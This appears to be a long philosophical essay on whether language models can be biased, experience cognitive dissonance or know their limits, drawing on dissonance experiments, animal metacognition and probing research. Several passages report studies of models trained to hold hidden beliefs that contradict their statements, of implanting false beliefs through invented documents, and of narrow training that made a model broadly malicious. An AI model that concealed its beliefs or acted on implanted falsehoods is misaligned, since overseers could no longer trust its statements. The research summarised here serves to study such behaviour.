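The name "resist" is misleading, because a larger value makes a unit easier to change. Attitudes have a value of 0.5, while actions have a value of 0.01 because a person cannot easily undo what they have done in public.

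*Simulation of Self-affirmation Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance* (Shultz and Lepper, 2000) gives settings for simulating students who oppose higher tuition fees but write an essay in favour of them. The attitude starts at −0.5 and the essay at +0.5. The weight between them has a strength of 0.5 if the student chose freely and 0.1 if the student had little choice. Each unit also inhibits itself with a weight of −0.5, which keeps activations from growing too large. The calculation below also sets the weight between the two sides of the attitude to −0.5. For simplicity, it holds the essay fixed and updates both attitude units once per round, whereas Shultz and Lepper updated units in random order.

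In the first round, the negative attitude unit receives −0.5 × 0.5 from the essay and −0.5 × 0.5 from itself. The sum is −0.5, and multiplying by the resist value of 0.5 gives −0.25. The unit therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375. The positive unit receives +0.25 from the essay and −0.25 from the negative unit, so it stays at 0, and the attitude has moved from −0.5 to −0.375. In the second round, the weakened negative unit no longer cancels the essay's support, and the positive unit begins to rise. Over thirty rounds, the attitude changes as follows:

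| Round | Free choice (0.5) | Little choice (0.1) | No link to the essay (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5 | +0.01 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| 10 | +0.28 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| 20 | +0.45 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| 30 | +0.49 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

The student who chose freely ends up in favour of higher fees. In the last column, the attitude fades even without the essay because the units inhibit themselves, so only the differences between the columns reflect the essay's influence. Shultz and Lepper define dissonance as the negative of consonance, leaving out the self-connections, divided by the number of relations between thoughts, which here is one. With free choice, dissonance falls from 0.25 to about −0.24, whereas with little choice it starts at only 0.05.

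### What the model reproduced

The model reproduced the results of several well-known experiments. *A Constraint Satisfaction Model of Cognitive Dissonance Phenomena* (Shultz and Lepper, 1992) simulates one in which an experimenter used either a mild or a severe threat to forbid children to play with an attractive toy. Children who had obeyed a mild threat later played with the toy less than those who had obeyed a severe one, but only if the experimenter had left the room. In the simulation, a mild threat also lowered the toy's value more than a severe one, and the gap was much larger when the experimenter was absent. In another experiment, women chose between two household appliances that they liked almost equally. Afterwards, their rating of the rejected appliance fell a lot, and their rating of the chosen one rose by less. Dissonance theory predicts that the two ratings will move apart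 but not which will move more. The model also reproduced the larger change in the rating of the rejected appliance.

The model also made the new prediction that when people choose between two things they do not much like, most of the change should come from a higher opinion of the one they choose. Shultz, Léveillé and Lepper (1999) tested this in *Free choice and cognitive dissonance revisited* by having 13-year-olds choose between posters. When the children chose between posters they did not much like, their opinion of the chosen one rose by a large amount.

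This prediction counts for more than the other successes, because researchers set the weights by hand for each experiment they already know about. They did check how sensitive the results were, and in the tuition simulation the pattern held when they randomly changed the starting values and weights by up to 100 per cent. But that simulation reproduces a difference between free choice and little choice, and the replication in 39 laboratories, on topics that included tuition fees, found almost none. Someone could fit the new result by giving both groups the same weight, on the grounds that both had felt fairly free. The model would then fit either outcome, so the match would be weak evidence that people's minds work this way.

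### Whether the view admits too much

McCarthy said, partly to provoke, that even a simple thermostat has beliefs. In his account, it can believe that the room is too hot, too cold or all right, and its goal is for the room to be all right. Many people find this absurd, and suspect that applying "belief" to thermostats makes the word meaningless.

McCarthy replies that he ascribes very little to the thermostat. It has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, no beliefs about its own beliefs and no understanding of the concept "too cold". Complexity alone does not give a machine beliefs either, since a car is more complicated than a thermostat but it is hard to say what it believes.

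The reply is more convincing when applied to one capacity at a time. A thermostat that always reads two degrees low will indicate "too cold" more often than it should, and engineers call such an instrument biased. But it is in only one of its three states at any moment, so it never has two beliefs that could conflict. It also has no way to detect when its reading is unreliable. A functionalist can therefore accept that a thermostat is biased in a minimal sense without accepting that it has dissonance or knows its limits.

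The consonance network is a harder case because it was built to play the role of dissonance. One reason to deny that it has dissonance is that its units are not about anything. In *Consonance Network Simulations of Arousal Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance*, Shultz and Lepper simulated people who opposed a pardon for Richard Nixon and then wrote in favour of one. They used the same starting values and weights as in the tuition study, so only their labels made one network about Nixon and the other about fees. The thermostat has a better claim to being about something, because the temperature of the room controls its state. Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions for representation explain the difference. An internal state must, among other things, carry information about the world and help cause behaviour, and the network's units carry no information about fees or Nixon.

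A system could meet those conditions and still settle its conflicts as the network does, in which case it is unclear whether anything in it would register the conflict. Shultz and Lepper calculate the dissonance score for their graphs, but the update rule does not use it, and each unit responds only to the units connected to it. Abelson's program, by contrast, compares a claim with its existing evaluations before it looks for an excuse. Shultz and Lepper stress that the same kind of settling can explain how people understand analogies or form impressions of others. If settling were enough for dissonance, understanding an analogy might count as dissonance too.

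A functionalist can respond by adding requirements to the role, such as the arousal that people seem to need before they change their attitudes. In the experiment on Nixon's pardon, participants had unknowingly taken a sedative, a stimulant or a placebo. The sedative almost eliminated the attitude change, and the stimulant increased it. Shultz and Lepper reproduced this pattern by multiplying the network's starting activations and weights by 0.5 for the sedative and 1.5 for the stimulant. If arousal matters only because it strengthens these effects, the multiplier is a crude equivalent. Someone who thinks that dissonance has to be unpleasant will answer that increasing a number in a program does not make anything unpleasant for the program.

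## The views that a system must model its own states, or feel them

A functionalist can include or leave out self-knowledge and feeling, depending on the role a state has to play. Two other views each require one of them. On the self-model view, a system has cognitive dissonance or knows its limits only if it represents its own states. On the experience view, it experiences dissonance only if the conflict feels like something to it. Someone can accept either view without the other. A program might keep an accurate log of its own contradictions and feel nothing. It is also possible that an animal feels uneasy without representing its own state.

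A person or system can be biased without noticing or feeling it, so neither view changes much about bias. A system would need a self-model only to recognise its bias.

### Why ignorance seems to require a self-model

As Mazor argues, someone who finds no memory of a name can conclude they never heard it only if they know they would have remembered it. A man who can't recall the name of his neighbour's dog seems to need similar knowledge of his own memory to decide whether to keep trying or ask the neighbour.

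Similar reasoning applies to dissonance. A reader who notices two newspaper columnists contradicting each other has no dissonance, because neither opinion is the reader's own. Festinger's theory, as Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues summarise it, concerns thoughts that a person perceives to be in conflict. On the self-model view, a system must therefore represent the conflicting attitudes or actions as its own to have dissonance. A functionalist can answer that two attitudes may weaken each other directly, as the units in the consonance network do, without anything representing whose they are.

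Researchers have argued most closely about how much self-representation is necessary in the case of animals, which can't say "I don't know".

### Monkeys, risk and uncertainty

When macaques have to judge which of two lines is longer, and can skip a trial to avoid a dull "time-out" for a wrong answer, most of them skip hard trials more often than easy ones. Some psychologists conclude that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that the monkeys only need to be uncertain. In their view, a monkey can weakly believe that the left line is longer, which is a thought about the world, without also thinking "I am uncertain whether the left line is longer", which is a thought about itself.

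They accept that a monkey could represent its own state without having a concept of it, much as a walker can think "that might be dangerous" about a shadowy shape without recognising it as a bear. But they require that representation to be about a mental state, and controlling or monitoring one is not enough. For example, part of the attention system checks sights and sounds for relevance, but it responds to what they represent, such as an approaching car, and not to the fact that the person is seeing or hearing it.

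In their explanation, the monkey imagines each available action, anticipates the likely result and reacts emotionally to it. To illustrate, suppose a reward is worth 1 to the monkey, a time-out −1 and skipping 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A blind guess between two options (p = 1/2) is worth 0, so skipping gains nothing, but a blind guess among six (p = 1/6) is worth −2/3, so skipping is better.

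Capuchin monkeys behaved much like this. They used the skip option poorly when there were two possible answers, and some researchers took this to mean that capuchins lack metacognition. With six possible answers, the capuchins began to skip sensibly. Carruthers and a colleague had earlier suggested that capuchins might simply be less sensitive to risk. The result fits this suggestion, but an animal that monitored its own uncertainty would also have more reason to skip when a guess was less likely to succeed. The calculation also requires a value for p, and it is harder to explain where the animal gets it.

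Carruthers and Williams also describe an experiment they ran with Nicholson and other colleagues on adults with and without autism. Everyone did a skipping task modelled on the monkeys' and stated their confidence in judgements about similar materials. If both tasks drew on the same self-monitoring, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other. The correlation was close to zero in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others at skipping but worse at judging their confidence, and only performance on the confidence task was related to how well people understood others' minds. Carruthers and Williams conclude that explicit metacognition is the ability to read minds, applied to oneself, and that the skipping task involves no metacognition. They concede that there could instead be two separate kinds of metacognition.

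They treat information-seeking similarly. A monkey that does not know which of two places holds food will look before choosing. They argue that the content of its curiosity is a question, such as "where is the food?", and that the monkey doesn't have to think "I don't know where the food is".

### Evaluating oneself without concepts of mental states

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, thinks there are two kinds of metacognition. Conceptual metacognition uses ideas such as "knowledge" and "belief" and theories about one's own abilities. Procedural metacognition uses cues from the activity itself, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind or how many alternatives a question brings up. The brain learns which cues have been associated with success in the past. These cues produce a feeling of confidence or doubt that guides the next decision,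 and a child can have this feeling without knowing what a belief is.

If Proust is right, the two kinds should sometimes diverge, and they do in young children. In one experiment, children of about three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, and then tried to pick the right partner for each animal. When asked how sure they were, they gave much the same answers whether they had been right or wrong. But when they had been right, they looked longer at the smiling faces that stood for high confidence. Proust's theory would also lead us to expect the near-zero correlation that Carruthers and Williams report, so that result doesn't decide between the two theories.

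An experiment on rats bears more directly on where p comes from. The rats had to identify the stronger smell in a mixture and then wait several seconds for a reward, but they could give up and start again. With the same mixture, they were more willing to wait after a correct choice than after an error, so they can't have been relying only on how difficult that mixture usually was. The activity of about a fifth of the neurons recorded in one region at the front of the brain also predicted whether the choice was right, and it followed accuracy rather than expected reward.

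Proust infers that the rats were monitoring their own performance. Someone who shares Carruthers's view can reply that the rats believed less strongly in their answers on the trials they got wrong. A weak belief would lower the reward the rats expected, without the rats representing the belief at all. Proust thinks this account must still explain what measures the strength of the belief and compares it with a threshold. Proust suggests that once Carruthers's theory of curiosity includes that mechanism, it may differ from procedural metacognition mainly in name.

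Carruthers worries that this makes metacognition trivial, because the systems that control movement also predict and correct their own results. Proust answers that those corrections happen automatically, whereas the whole animal can act on a feeling of doubt or disregard it.

When a language model gives many possible next tokens a similar probability, its answers vary from one attempt to the next, although nothing in the model has to represent that spread. If another part of the model detected the spread and made the model decline to answer, it would be monitoring itself in roughly Proust's sense, apart from the feeling. If the model declined because the question looked hard, it would be responding to the question rather than to its own state. Carruthers's stricter standard would require a state that is about the model's own uncertainty, and he would not accept detection and control alone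 as proof of such a state.

### Whether dissonance has to be uncomfortable

In his 1957 book, quoted in *Dissonance Arousal* (Croyle and Cooper, 1983), Festinger described dissonance as a "psychologically uncomfortable" tension. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues say that every major revision of the theory has kept the assumption that cognitive conflict produces a negative emotional state. If they are right, detecting a contradiction and calmly correcting it is not dissonance.

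In *Dissonance and the pill* (1974), the psychologists Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested whether tension matters. They had 77 male first-year students write essays against their own views, and gave some of them much more choice than others about whether to write. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel say in a teaching video that the essays were about a ban on inflammatory speakers. Each student had just taken a pill, supposedly for a separate experiment. It was a placebo, but the researchers told one group that it would make them tense, another that it would relax them, and a third that it would have no side effects.

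The three descriptions gave the students different ways to explain any tension they felt. A student who expected the pill to make him tense could blame the pill and keep his opinion. One who expected it to relax him had to find another cause, and the essay was the obvious one. Among the students who expected no side effects, those with more choice changed their attitudes more, as dissonance theory predicts, and also reported more tension. The effect of choice on attitudes almost disappeared among students who expected tension and grew among those who expected to relax.

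This design is ingenious, but Sleegers and colleagues list it as having only about ten people in each condition. It also depends on the effect of choice, which did not appear in the replication in 39 laboratories.

The later study with real drugs supports the same idea, since a sedative reduced attitude change and a stimulant increased it. Croyle and Cooper add that participants on the stimulant changed their attitudes even when they had little choice about writing. So a drug that raises arousal could apparently produce some of the same attitude change as dissonance. But arousal is a bodily state, and a drug's effect on opinions does not show that the person felt discomfort.

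Croyle and Cooper tried to measure the arousal directly. In their first experiment, ten students who freely wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus moved 7.2 points towards the ban on a 31-point scale, against about 2.5 points in each of two comparison groups. They then repeated the procedure on new students with electrodes on their fingers. Those who freely argued against their own view showed more spontaneous changes in skin conductance, a sign of arousal (8.1 on average, against 4.6 and 5.5 in the comparison groups), but this time they didn't change their attitudes. Croyle and Cooper suggest that the students blamed their tension on the recording equipment. That would fit the pill experiment, but the researchers still never found the arousal and the attitude change in the same people.

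Another difficulty is that, in some studies, people who reported more discomfort changed their attitudes less, though one might expect them to change more if discomfort drives the change. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018), in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, found this pattern in two studies, of 44 and 106 students. In the first, students wrote in favour of looser rules on animal testing, and those who had felt worse while writing supported the proposal less. Vaidis and colleagues also found that the students who felt most conflicted ended up least favourable to the policy they had argued for, and found no sign in their analysis that discomfort had produced the attitude change.

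The finding does not refute Festinger, because both teams asked about feelings only after the essay. Students who had already changed their minds might have remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Students with strong opinions might also have disliked the task more and been less likely to change their minds. Earlier studies had mixed results, and in at least one, more tension went with more attitude change.

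### Bem's alternative

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which holds that people often work out their attitudes from their own behaviour and its circumstances, much as an onlooker would. An onlooker who hears a student praise a dull task for one dollar may conclude that the student enjoyed it. If the student got twenty dollars, the money explains the praise. Bem thought that the student reasons about himself in the same way, so the theory predicts Festinger and Carlsmith's result without assuming any conflict or unpleasant feeling.

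The pill experiment is hard for Bem's theory to explain, because a belief about a pill's side effects should not alter what a student infers from having written an essay. Vaidis and colleagues also count the discomfort in their study against his theory, but this goes a little too far. The students could have felt uncomfortable and still inferred their new opinions from what they had written, especially since the discomfort did not seem to explain the change.

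The two theories require different things of an AI. To change its opinion in Bem's way, a system has to treat an action as its own and draw a conclusion about itself. That requires at least a rudimentary self-model, but the system doesn't have to feel anything. A change of opinion is therefore weak evidence of dissonance on the view that dissonance must be felt.

### What theories of consciousness require

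Whether a machine could feel discomfort depends partly on what makes any state conscious. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when its owner represents itself as being in that state. A system would therefore feel a contradiction only if it suitably represented its own reaction to the contradiction. These theories connect the self-model and experience views by making feeling a state depend on modelling it. They also set a demanding standard. Carruthers argues in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* that they make it unlikely that many animals have conscious experiences.

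Comstock (2019) argues that metacognition is always conscious, since it is hard to see how someone could think about their own thoughts without being conscious of doing so. This argument is persuasive for deliberate reflection in people, but less so for a program that checks its own error log. Proust also gives consciousness a part in metacognition. An animal has to weigh its confidence against possible rewards and dangers, and Proust thinks conscious feelings provide a common scale for comparing them.

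Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the mind as many specialised processes working in parallel, with a shared workspace that can hold only a little information at a time. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and becomes available to the other processes. The theory does not require the mind to have a further state about that information. A conflict between two attitudes would therefore be conscious if it reached memory, planning and speech together, but not if it only altered one answer.

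The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the biological view that consciousness is closely tied to being alive. A brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of its body, including its heartbeat and temperature, and Seth thinks emotions are rooted in this regulation. Proust cites related evidence that the brain's responses to heartbeats vary with how much a person's thoughts are about themselves. If feeling depends on a living body, a language model would feel no discomfort, however it handled contradictions. But the heartbeat evidence comes from humans, so it can't establish that every kind of mind needs a body.

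In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness. They looked for these properties in the design of AI systems rather than in what the systems say. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts.

Four of the indicators, including a workspace with limited capacity and the broadcasting of its contents to the system's specialised parts, come from global workspace theory. One indicator from higher-order theories is a form of metacognition in which the system monitors its own perceptions and separates reliable ones from noise. A system with more indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but no number of them proves that it is conscious. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that none of the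 systems they examined was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their conclusion covers systems from 2023 and earlier, but the method can be applied to newer ones.

Even a system with all 14 indicator properties might not experience dissonance. The indicators concern whether a system has any experience, and Festinger's theory requires an unpleasant one. A conscious system could notice that it had contradicted itself and not be bothered. Finding emotion-related features in a model's activations would not be enough to show dissonance either, because a feature can influence what a model writes about distress without the model feeling any.

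### What each view requires

The table sets out what would have to be true of a system for each description to be literally correct.

| View | Bias | Cognitive dissonance | Knowing its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationary | An attitude of the system's own, beyond patterns in its training text or prompt | Conflicting attitudes of its own, beyond lines that suit a character | Knowledge of its own, and some internal difference between having an answer and lacking one |
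| Functionalist | A tendency that pushes its conclusions further than the evidence supports | A conflict among its attitudes or actions that produces a state which leads it to change one of them | A sign of missing information that changes what it does |
| Self-model | The same as for the functionalist, with a self-model needed only to recognise the bias | A representation of the conflicting attitudes or actions as its own | A state that tracks its own knowledge or performance; whether it must also be about that knowledge is disputed |
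| Experience | The same as for the functionalist, with no feeling needed | A conflict that feels unpleasant to the system | No feeling needed, unless metacognition itself has to be conscious |

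## Whether language models have beliefs that could be biased or in conflict

The admissions program that rejected Mary was biased whether or not it had beliefs, but a system can't be in conflict with itself unless it has beliefs or other attitudes. So before asking whether a model notices its contradictions, it helps to know whether it has beliefs and whether two conflicting beliefs belong to the same believer.

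### Four conditions for belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They give four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

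- Accuracy: the state should be right about settled facts that the model had every chance to learn. A state that marked "Paris is in France" and similar sentences false half the time would fail.
- Coherence: the state should respect logic and ignore mere rewording. It would fail if it marked "the cup is to the right of the dog" true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" false.
- Uniformity: the state should work in the same way across subjects. A direction in the activations that separated true from false sentences about numbers, but not about cities, would fail.
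- Use: the state should affect the output as a belief would. Suppose researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If the push makes no difference to the answer, the state fails.

Two of these conditions exist partly for practical reasons. A model trained entirely on lies might draw sensible conclusions from them and still fail the accuracy condition, but researchers can check whether a belief is true more easily than whether it is reasonable. A model might also represent truth differently for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it would then have beliefs in some sense, although researchers would struggle to identify them.

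Coherence matters most for dissonance. Like McCarthy, Herrmann and Levinstein require only rough consistency, so a model could have a few contradictory beliefs among many consistent ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also distinguishes acting on one's stated beliefs from having beliefs that obey the laws of probability. Someone might put the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of a dry day at 50 per cent, and still reliably take an umbrella when they expect rain.

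### What truth probes detect

Probes can often separate true statements from false ones, but they may do so by detecting something other than belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt two kinds of probe for Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained the first kind on labelled statements about subjects such as animals and cities. When tested on scientific facts, it was right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. When they negated the test sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A probe that responded to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would behave this way. Training on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

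The second method, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It takes pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and looks for a probe p that makes this quantity small on average:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. But suppose a probe gives 0.97 to every plain sentence and 0.03 to every negated one. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.0009, although the probe has detected only the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this. At the model's last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.968 to plain sentences and 0.035 to negated ones, and was right 55 per cent of the time.

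Better training data might solve the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the difficulty is more general. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe could detect either property instead of truth. Requiring the probe's outputs to be logically consistent does not rule this out, because the probability that a sentence is "true and widely believed" also adds up to 1 with the probability that it is not.

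Even a perfectly accurate probe might extract information that the model doesn't use, and so fail to read its beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster predicts prices well using only the uncle's tips, by reversing them. But the forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own predictions.

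Some later work addresses the condition of use. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites experiments in which pushing activations along a truth direction made a model's answers more truthful. But what this kind of direction represents can depend on the context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues built a probe for factual answers and then told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few examples, the probe classified the wrong answers as factual. It had apparently been detecting the appropriate answer, which is normally the true one.

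In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The models' written reasoning revealed these beliefs, so Cooney could check the detectors against it. Detectors based on activations had worked on models prompted to lie, but did much worse on the models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

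### Facts that researchers implant

Another way to study belief is to give a model a false one and see how widely the model applies it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers stated the claim in a persuasive prompt, edited the weights associated with the original fact, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true.

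Researchers tested whether the model applied the claim without a reminder by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on the documents usually answered as if the claim were true, while models with edited weights mostly did not.

The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and asked what they actually believed. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas models trained on the documents usually defended it. Longer reasoning made little difference. One model's reasoning mentioned that 350 °F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450 °F.

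An ordinary truth probe did not reveal this difference. Whether the model had been prompted or trained on documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, even though the prompted model often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probe's result alone therefore does not show that a model has a lasting belief.

Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe in a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news events. They caution that a detectable difference need not mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text, and the probe may have detected that difference.

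Models were less consistent about claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, when it follows an inverse square law, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find errors in a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The model may have two conflicting beliefs, or two habits that different requests trigger.

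### One degree of belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested language models for coherence using only their behaviour. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average. Each case had 16 separate prompts. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

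Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with one number, z, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

log[Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = αⱼ + βⱼ log[z / (1 − z)]

where βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If βⱼ is 1 and αⱼ is log 2, for instance, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is one third.

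They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a second number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

Less capable models were much harder to predict and more sensitive to how a choice was framed. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent choices as a probability threshold of one third, as a rule that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet at two to one. Weaker models often required a higher probability before they would bet, but the strongest models showed little of this effect. The deflationist argument that answers merely follow the wording is therefore weaker for recent models, at least for choices like these.

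However, agreement among the answers does not prove that one internal state produced them. All the prompts about a patient included the same medical information, so 16 separate computations that each responded to the patient's age would also tend to agree. To rule this out, researchers would have to find the shared state and change it, as the condition of use requires. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

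### Understanding what a belief is

A system might have beliefs without understanding what a belief is. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested this understanding in 24 models with 13,000 questions. In some questions, a user states a belief and the model is asked whether the user believes it. The right answer is yes even if the belief is false, because the question is about the user. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent to 64.4 per cent when the belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

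According to a Nature Asia press release (2025), the models tended to correct the user's mistake instead of acknowledging that the user believed it. They did much better when the false belief was someone else's. Among models released since May 2024, accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs was only 1.6 per cent lower for false beliefs than for true ones. These models can apparently represent that a person believes something false, so the failure with users' beliefs may come from a habit of correcting users. That failure is weak evidence that the models lack beliefs of their own.

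### What holds the belief

Even if a language model has beliefs, it is unclear what exactly has them, because the same weights can be used in thousands of conversations at once and produce many different characters. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates.

The most obvious candidate for holding beliefs is the model itself, meaning its weights and design. The philosopher David Chalmers objects that the model does not change during a conversation and behaves too differently across contexts to have one set of beliefs. A particular computer is no better a candidate, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at the same time.

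Beckmann and Butlin prefer one of the candidates that others had proposed, a single model's processing of a single conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the steps of this processing are too loosely connected to form a lasting mind, because only the transcript and the weights carry over from one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also draws on internal results from earlier tokens. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 signals, each 128 numbers long. Some of these signals resemble intentions. For example, when Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Birch could answer that all these signals can be recomputed from the transcript and weights, and that companies often do this when a conversation moves to another server.

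Beliefs might also belong to a character the model plays. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction in one model's activations that tracks which tasks it prefers. When the model played its usual assistant, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but it was strongly active for phishing when the model played an evil character. The character that holds the beliefs could exist within one conversation, or it could be what *This Is So Claude!* (2026) calls the "model-persona", which groups together all the stretches of conversation in which the same model plays the same character. Both options require characters to be distinct and stable, and the evidence for this is still preliminary.

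Experimental results differ on whether a model's representation of truth changes with the character it plays. Lampinen and colleagues replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B and classified answers with a probe trained to withstand the opposite-day prompt. In one script, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's classification of answers on that topic reversed, and the model's accuracy on such questions fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95 per cent. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the classification switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change of belief.

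Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. With only a prompt, the model always identified itself as the character, but the probe scores changed little for false claims the character would have believed. Further training had larger effects. The table shows how much the probe scores for false claims rose, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, and how often the model defended such claims when challenged.

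| Training | Rise in probe score | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Longer training on the character's outlook and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful training that made the model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it uses different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities for its probe score.

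The two studies' results may differ because the models were given different kinds of text. Lampinen and colleagues' scripts, like Slocum and colleagues' persuasive prompts, made the kind of claims that the researchers then tested, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts mainly described a person.

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that a model's beliefs depend on both its weights and the conversation. They had two models reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. But answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict those given after another, as one would expect if the weights supplied part of the belief.

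### What counts as a contradiction

Suppose a model says in one place that it is conscious and in another that it is not, and nothing in between gave it a reason to change its mind. Whether it has contradicted itself depends on what the believer is:

| The believer | Same character, two conversations | Same character, one conversation | Two characters, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
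| One model's processing of one conversation | Two believers disagree | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| A character within one conversation | Two believers disagree | Contradiction | Two believers disagree |
| A character across conversations | Contradiction | Contradiction | Two believers disagree |

Whether some reported contradictions show inconsistent beliefs also depends on what counts as the believer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models with narrow extra training contradict themselves when researchers sample their answers repeatedly. If the model is the believer, it holds inconsistent views, but if each sampled conversation has its own believer, those believers disagree with each other, as two people might. The same question arises for the model that used the false law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another.

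Dissonance also depends on whether the two beliefs can affect each other. Separate conversations use the same weights but do not share activations, so a claim in one cannot affect a claim in the other unless a memory tool or later training brings them together. The best place to look for dissonance is therefore within a single conversation. Bias doesn't require this interaction, since a model can rate women lower in each conversation separately.

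## Whether a model's bias is its own or its training data's

People who accept that a model can be biased often say that the bias belongs to the text it learned from. Whether they are right depends partly on what a bias is. Philosophers have two main theories, and under both a system can be biased without knowing it. The theories differ on whether a bias is always a fault, which affects how much the training data can be blamed for a model's bias.

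### Two theories of bias

Evidence rarely settles a question by itself. The pattern of light on a person's retina could come from many scenes, and the sentences a child hears fit many grammars. Something has to favour one conclusion over the others, and Johnson calls whatever does this systematically a bias. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, takes the same view and argues that people without biases would know less, because they could never draw conclusions beyond what they had observed. Tom Mitchell made a similar argument in computer science in 1980, when he wrote that a program cannot learn from examples without an "inductive bias", since past cases alone do not determine what to predict about a new one.

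This theory identifies a bias by its inputs and outputs, so different processes can produce the same bias. Johnson calls the three evaluators who rejected Mary's application Mr. T, Ms. O and MatGPT. All three go from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. Mr. T uses an explicit belief, Ms. O perhaps uses an automatic association that she does not notice, and MatGPT uses a comparison with past students. Even someone who is aware of every step can miss the pattern. Johnson's example is a chess player who thinks about each move and is then surprised when an opponent complains that the player always tries to get their queen out early.

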